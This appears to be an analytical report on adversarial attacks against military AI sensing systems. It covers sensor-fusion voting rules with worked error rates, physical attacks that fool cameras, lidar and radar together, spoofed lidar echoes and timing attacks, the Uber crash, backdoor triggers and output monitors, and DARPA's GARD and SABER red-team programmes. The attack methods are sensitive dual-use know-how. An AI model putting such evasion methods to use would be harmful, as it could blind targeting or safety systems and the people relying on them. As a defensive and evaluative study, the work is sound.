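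A computed pattern works by changing the colours of a surface. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) barely registers a layer of ink, because the strength of its echoes depends mostly on an object's shape and material. The radar also has its own model, which learned from radar images and responds to different features. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect a printed patch to fail against SAR and signals intelligence, although they did not test a fusion system.

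### Three voting rules compared

Suppose the operator in the invented example has three kinds of sensor covering the same 100,000 tiles, 20 of which contain a launcher. Each sensor's model reports 90 per cent of launchers and 0.1 per cent of empty tiles, and the three sensors' errors are unrelated. If p is the probability that one sensor raises an alarm about a tile, the probability that the whole system does so is:

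- any sensor: 1 − (1 − p)³
- majority: 3p²(1 − p) + p³
- all sensors: p³

The results use p = 0.9 for launchers and p = 0.001 for empty tiles. The last two columns of the table assume an attack that always fools the camera and does not affect the other sensors.

| Rule | Launchers reported | False alarms | Launchers reported if camouflage beats the camera | Alarms from 200 decoys that fool the camera |
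|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sensor | 20.0 | 300 | 19.8 | 200 |
| Majority | 19.4 | 0.3 | 16.2 | 0.4 |
| All sensors | 14.6 | Almost 0 | 0 | Almost 0 |

Launchers are hard to hide from the "any sensor" rule, but it produces 320 alarms before the adversary acts, and the analysts have time to check only 150. If they pick alarms at random, they find about nine launchers, half as many as with a single sensor. The majority rule misses about three launchers because of the camouflage but rejects nearly all the decoys. The "all sensors" rule reports nothing once the camera fails, whether because of camouflage or a cracked lens.

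The operator can reduce false alarms under the "any sensor" rule by raising each sensor's threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.0001, each sensor reports 74 per cent of launchers. Together they report more than 19 of the 20, with only about 30 false alarms. If camouflage hides the launchers from the camera, they still report more than 18. But every decoy that fools the camera still raises an alarm.

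These figures no longer hold if the sensors share a weakness. Suppose that half of each sensor's errors have a cause that affects all three. One launcher in 20 stands in a steel barn where no sensor can detect it, and one in 2,000 of the tiles without a launcher contains a lorry carrying steel pipes and a military radio, which all three sensors report as a launcher. Each sensor would still score the same when tested alone, but the "any sensor" rule would now miss 5 per cent of launchers instead of 0.1 per cent, and the majority rule would raise about 50 false alarms instead of 0.3.

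### Attacks on several sensors at once

An adversary can also create a shared weakness. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an object designed to evade a camera and a lidar together. Lidar, which is common on driverless cars, measures distance with laser pulses. An object's shape affects both the photograph and the laser echoes, so an attacker can search for a shape that defeats both sensors. The team 3D-printed the object and recorded it with real sensors. They also found that the attack transferred between fusion methods. Zhang and colleagues were therefore already out of date when they wrote in 2022 that adversarial attacks were limited to one kind of sensor.

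*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, credits a team led by Li with the first comprehensive study, in 2024, of using a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar. All this research concerns road traffic. An army could bolt shaped panels onto a launcher, but these studies do not show whether that would hide something so large from a satellite.

Other attacks target both the visible-light and infrared cameras that many drones carry. *CDUPatch* (2025) uses the link between a surface's colour and its temperature to disturb both images with one coloured patch. *MEC-Patch* (2026) uses differences in how strongly materials give off heat. Both cameras record an object's surface, so adding an infrared camera to an ordinary one may protect the operator less than adding radar.

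An adversary can sometimes defeat sensor fusion by fooling only one sensor. Many fusion systems, rather than taking votes, use a single neural network that receives the data from every sensor and learns how much to rely on each. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that moderate distortion of the camera images alone caused severe failures in both detecting objects and estimating distance. It notes that the cameras supplied dense detail while the car radar supplied relatively few measurements. A SAR image contains far more detail than car radar data, so a military network might rely on its radar more.

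Attackers can also use fusion to create false positives. The survey describes an attack by Hallyburton and colleagues (2022) that used fake laser echoes to compromise all eight perception systems tested, some with lidar alone and others with lidar and a camera. The fake echoes lie in the same direction as a real car but at a different distance. A single camera measures distance poorly, so its image of the real car seems to confirm the fake one.

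*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on driverless vehicles, proposes faking a camera signal as well, so that both sensors report an object where there is none. The two signals would have to occur within 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. A dummy launcher with a metal reflector doesn't require this timing, because both sensors record the same physical object.

### The Uber crash and tracking over time

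On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road with a bicycle. The car had lidar, radar and a camera. Zhang and colleagues studied the official accident report to learn how a system with three kinds of sensor could fail.

In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of where she had been. Its record of her movement therefore lasted less than a second on average, too short to predict that she would cross the car's path. It also treated anything it classified as "other" as stationary. The camera did not detect her until two seconds before impact.

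Zhang and colleagues judge that two of the three sensor systems failed to detect the pedestrian correctly in the Uber crash, so a majority vote would have failed too. They conclude that a case that is unusual for one sensor may also be unusual for another. However, Uber's software apparently did not take votes and seems to have relied on whichever sensor reported something. The crash therefore shows how a vote could fail, but it did not test one.

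They recommend that a fusion system keep a running list of objects and match each new detection to an object on the list, whatever label the detector gives it. A multi-hypothesis tracker does something similar, but keeps several possible matches until later data rule some out. If a detector labels a vehicle as a launcher, then a lorry, then a building, a tracker that ignores the labels still records one object moving at 50 kilometres an hour, which can't be a building. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changes, and the accident investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision.

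Tracking needs sensors whose clocks agree, and *Safety in Embodied AI* describes an attack called DejaVu that disrupts their timing. Delaying the lidar by one frame cut mean average precision (mAP) by 88.5 per cent, and delaying the camera by three frames cut a standard tracking score by 73 per cent. *SoK* (2025), an earlier review of attacks on driverless vehicles, cites attacks designed for trackers, including one that causes both false negatives and false positives. Tracking also adds little when a launcher is parked and a satellite passes over once a day.

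### Provenance and access control

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from and who has handled it. If an operator discovers that one labeller was working for the enemy, the record shows which pictures that person labelled, so the operator can remove them before retraining the model. Provenance also helps with fusion, because the system can count three briefings that all derive from one social media post as a single source.

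Access control limits who can read or change the data. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter from a review of how the US Air Force tests AI, recommends zero trust, in which every user, device and program must prove its identity and its right to the data, even inside the operator's own network. The committee wanted training and test data protected as well as the model is, because an adversary who alters the test data can hide a fault from the testers. At the time, the Pentagon was applying zero trust only to its office networks and similar enterprise systems.

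The committee argues that zero trust could cover "much, if not all" of the ways to attack an AI system, which seems too optimistic. Authentication can prove that a photograph came from the operator's own drone, but not that the tank in the photograph is real. In the same chapter, the committee acknowledges that camouflage and deception can corrupt training data and mislead models even when cyber defences are strong, and that zero trust may not extend to public training data.

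Access control matters most against backdoors. The committee considers it impossible to test a model against every trigger an adversary might have chosen, so the operator has to make it difficult to plant one. The committee also suggests software that monitors the model's output and reacts when performance drops. Testers can simulate a backdoor attack to check whether the monitor detects it. The monitor could catch a model that suddenly labels every vehicle a lorry, but probably not one that misses a single launcher with a yellow square on its roof.

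### Secrecy about models and data

Zhang and colleagues advise armed forces to protect a model's weights and training data above all. Their own experiment only modestly supports this advice, because the attacks worked nearly as well when everything was secret. They describe an adversary's advantage from knowing such details as minor, and suggest comparing it with the cost of protecting them.

The National Academies committee has more faith in secrecy. It found that existing research mostly assumes attackers have unimpeded access to the model, which it thinks is unlikely given the protections on Air Force systems. But it says attacks developed on more accessible models may still work against a protected one. Repeated queries can also expose a model's training data and, if engineers trained the model heavily on known attacks, may reveal which attacks they prepared for.

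The committee briefly suggests "battle reserve" models, which an operator would presumably keep out of use until a war. An adversary could not probe such a model in peacetime or capture a drone carrying it, but nobody would have used the model in the field before it was needed.

### How fast an operator can react

Zhang and colleagues compare attacks on AI with electronic warfare in the Second World War, when both sides kept developing radio and radar equipment and ways to defeat it. They conclude that it mattered how quickly a side recognised that the enemy had defeated a device, withdrew it and issued a replacement. They then estimate how long similar steps would take for an AI system.

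| Step | Work involved | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Detect the attack | Highly variable |
| Decide | Develop a software patch, a countermeasure or new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Deploy software | Install the update | Hours |
| Deploy people | Train staff in the changes | Weeks |

The times come from a diagram and are not based on measurements. Noticing the attack is the hardest step to estimate because it depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often people make spot checks. The comparison with radar is weakest for this step, because jamming often shows up on a radar screen as clutter, whereas a missed launcher leaves no trace.

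Random spot checks are a poor way to find missed targets when targets are rare. In the invented example, camouflage hides ten launchers among nearly 100,000 tiles that raised no alarm. If the analysts check 1,000 of those tiles at random, they have about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one launcher. They would have to check about 26,000 tiles for a 95 per cent chance.

A better check uses targets the operator has found by other means. Suppose intercepted radio messages lead to five launchers, and the operator looks up how the image detector scored those five places. A detector that normally reports 90 per cent of launchers would miss four or more out of five only about once in 2,000 checks. The operator can therefore learn more from five known launchers than from thousands of random tiles, provided the five are typical of the rest.

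Zhang and colleagues expect that once the operator notices an attack, retraining will make it useless, so an adversary can use each attack only once. They doubt that anyone would keep repainting a patch as large as a football field if the operator could detect it within days. Repainting a lorry is much cheaper, as the changing paint schemes in Ukraine suggest. If an army changes its pattern every week and the operator needs ten days to prepare an update, each update arrives after the army has stopped using the pattern it addresses.

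Fast retraining can also let the adversary influence what the model learns. The National Academies committee recommends separating training data from operational networks, but warns that this conflicts with updating models in near real time with sensor recordings from the field. Some of those recordings show scenes the adversary has arranged, and if engineers skip checks to save time, they can gradually shift the model in the adversary's favour.

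### What military testing has published

The National Academies committee found that standard test datasets are inadequate for simulating attacks in real operations. It also found that defences designed for known attacks do not work against novel ones, and that nobody understood well how attacks affect people and AI working together. These were judgements about existing research, and the chapter reports no attack on an Air Force system and no error rates.

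The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had already been funding better defences through a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme aimed to resist broad categories of attack rather than one attack at a time. It produced public tools, including Armory, a platform for repeatable tests, and APRICOT, a collection of images for research on physical patches.

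By March 2024, DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for fiscal 2025, because the work was ending. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, called the defences state-of-the-art, but neither he nor DARPA's programme summary gave figures for how well they protect a military system.

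A newer DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tries to measure the danger instead. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most attacks have been demonstrated in laboratories where researchers control the data and can examine the model. DARPA's *SABER* describes the operational risks as "largely unknown". The programme funds a red team, which plays the adversary by attacking existing systems with physical objects, computed patterns, hacking and electronic warfare.

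Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, set out two exercises of nine months each. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle that may carry cameras, thermal sensors, lidar and radar. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. The red team's score is:

R = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

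P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to 1. A higher R means a more effective red team. DARPA wants R to rise to 10, then 20, then 40 per cent above its first value during each exercise.

The score combines the damage an attack does with the time and cost it takes, so it can rise even when the damage does not. If the weights are equal and P, T and C all start at 0.5, R is 2. If the red team then halves the time and cost but does no more damage, R rises to 3, which exceeds the 40 per cent goal. Bastian's slides also define the drone's performance under attack as its failure rate, which would lower R when an attack succeeds, so he presumably meant its success rate. Neither measure separates false negatives from false positives, although a vehicle might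 slow down because it detects obstacles that do not exist.

The exercises could still answer questions that laboratory work leaves open. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team must consider several sensors at once and will test poisoned data. It will work with different levels of access to the system, which could show how well secrecy protects real equipment. DARPA will also take into account the effect on the decisions of a person supervising the system. But the programme does not cover language models or improving the defences of the tested systems.

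SABER was still at an early stage when the first contracts became public. In February 2026, BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract and Lockheed Martin won one for $4.7 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. None of these announcements includes results. SABER is a Secret programme and DARPA must approve any publication, so its error rates may never become public.
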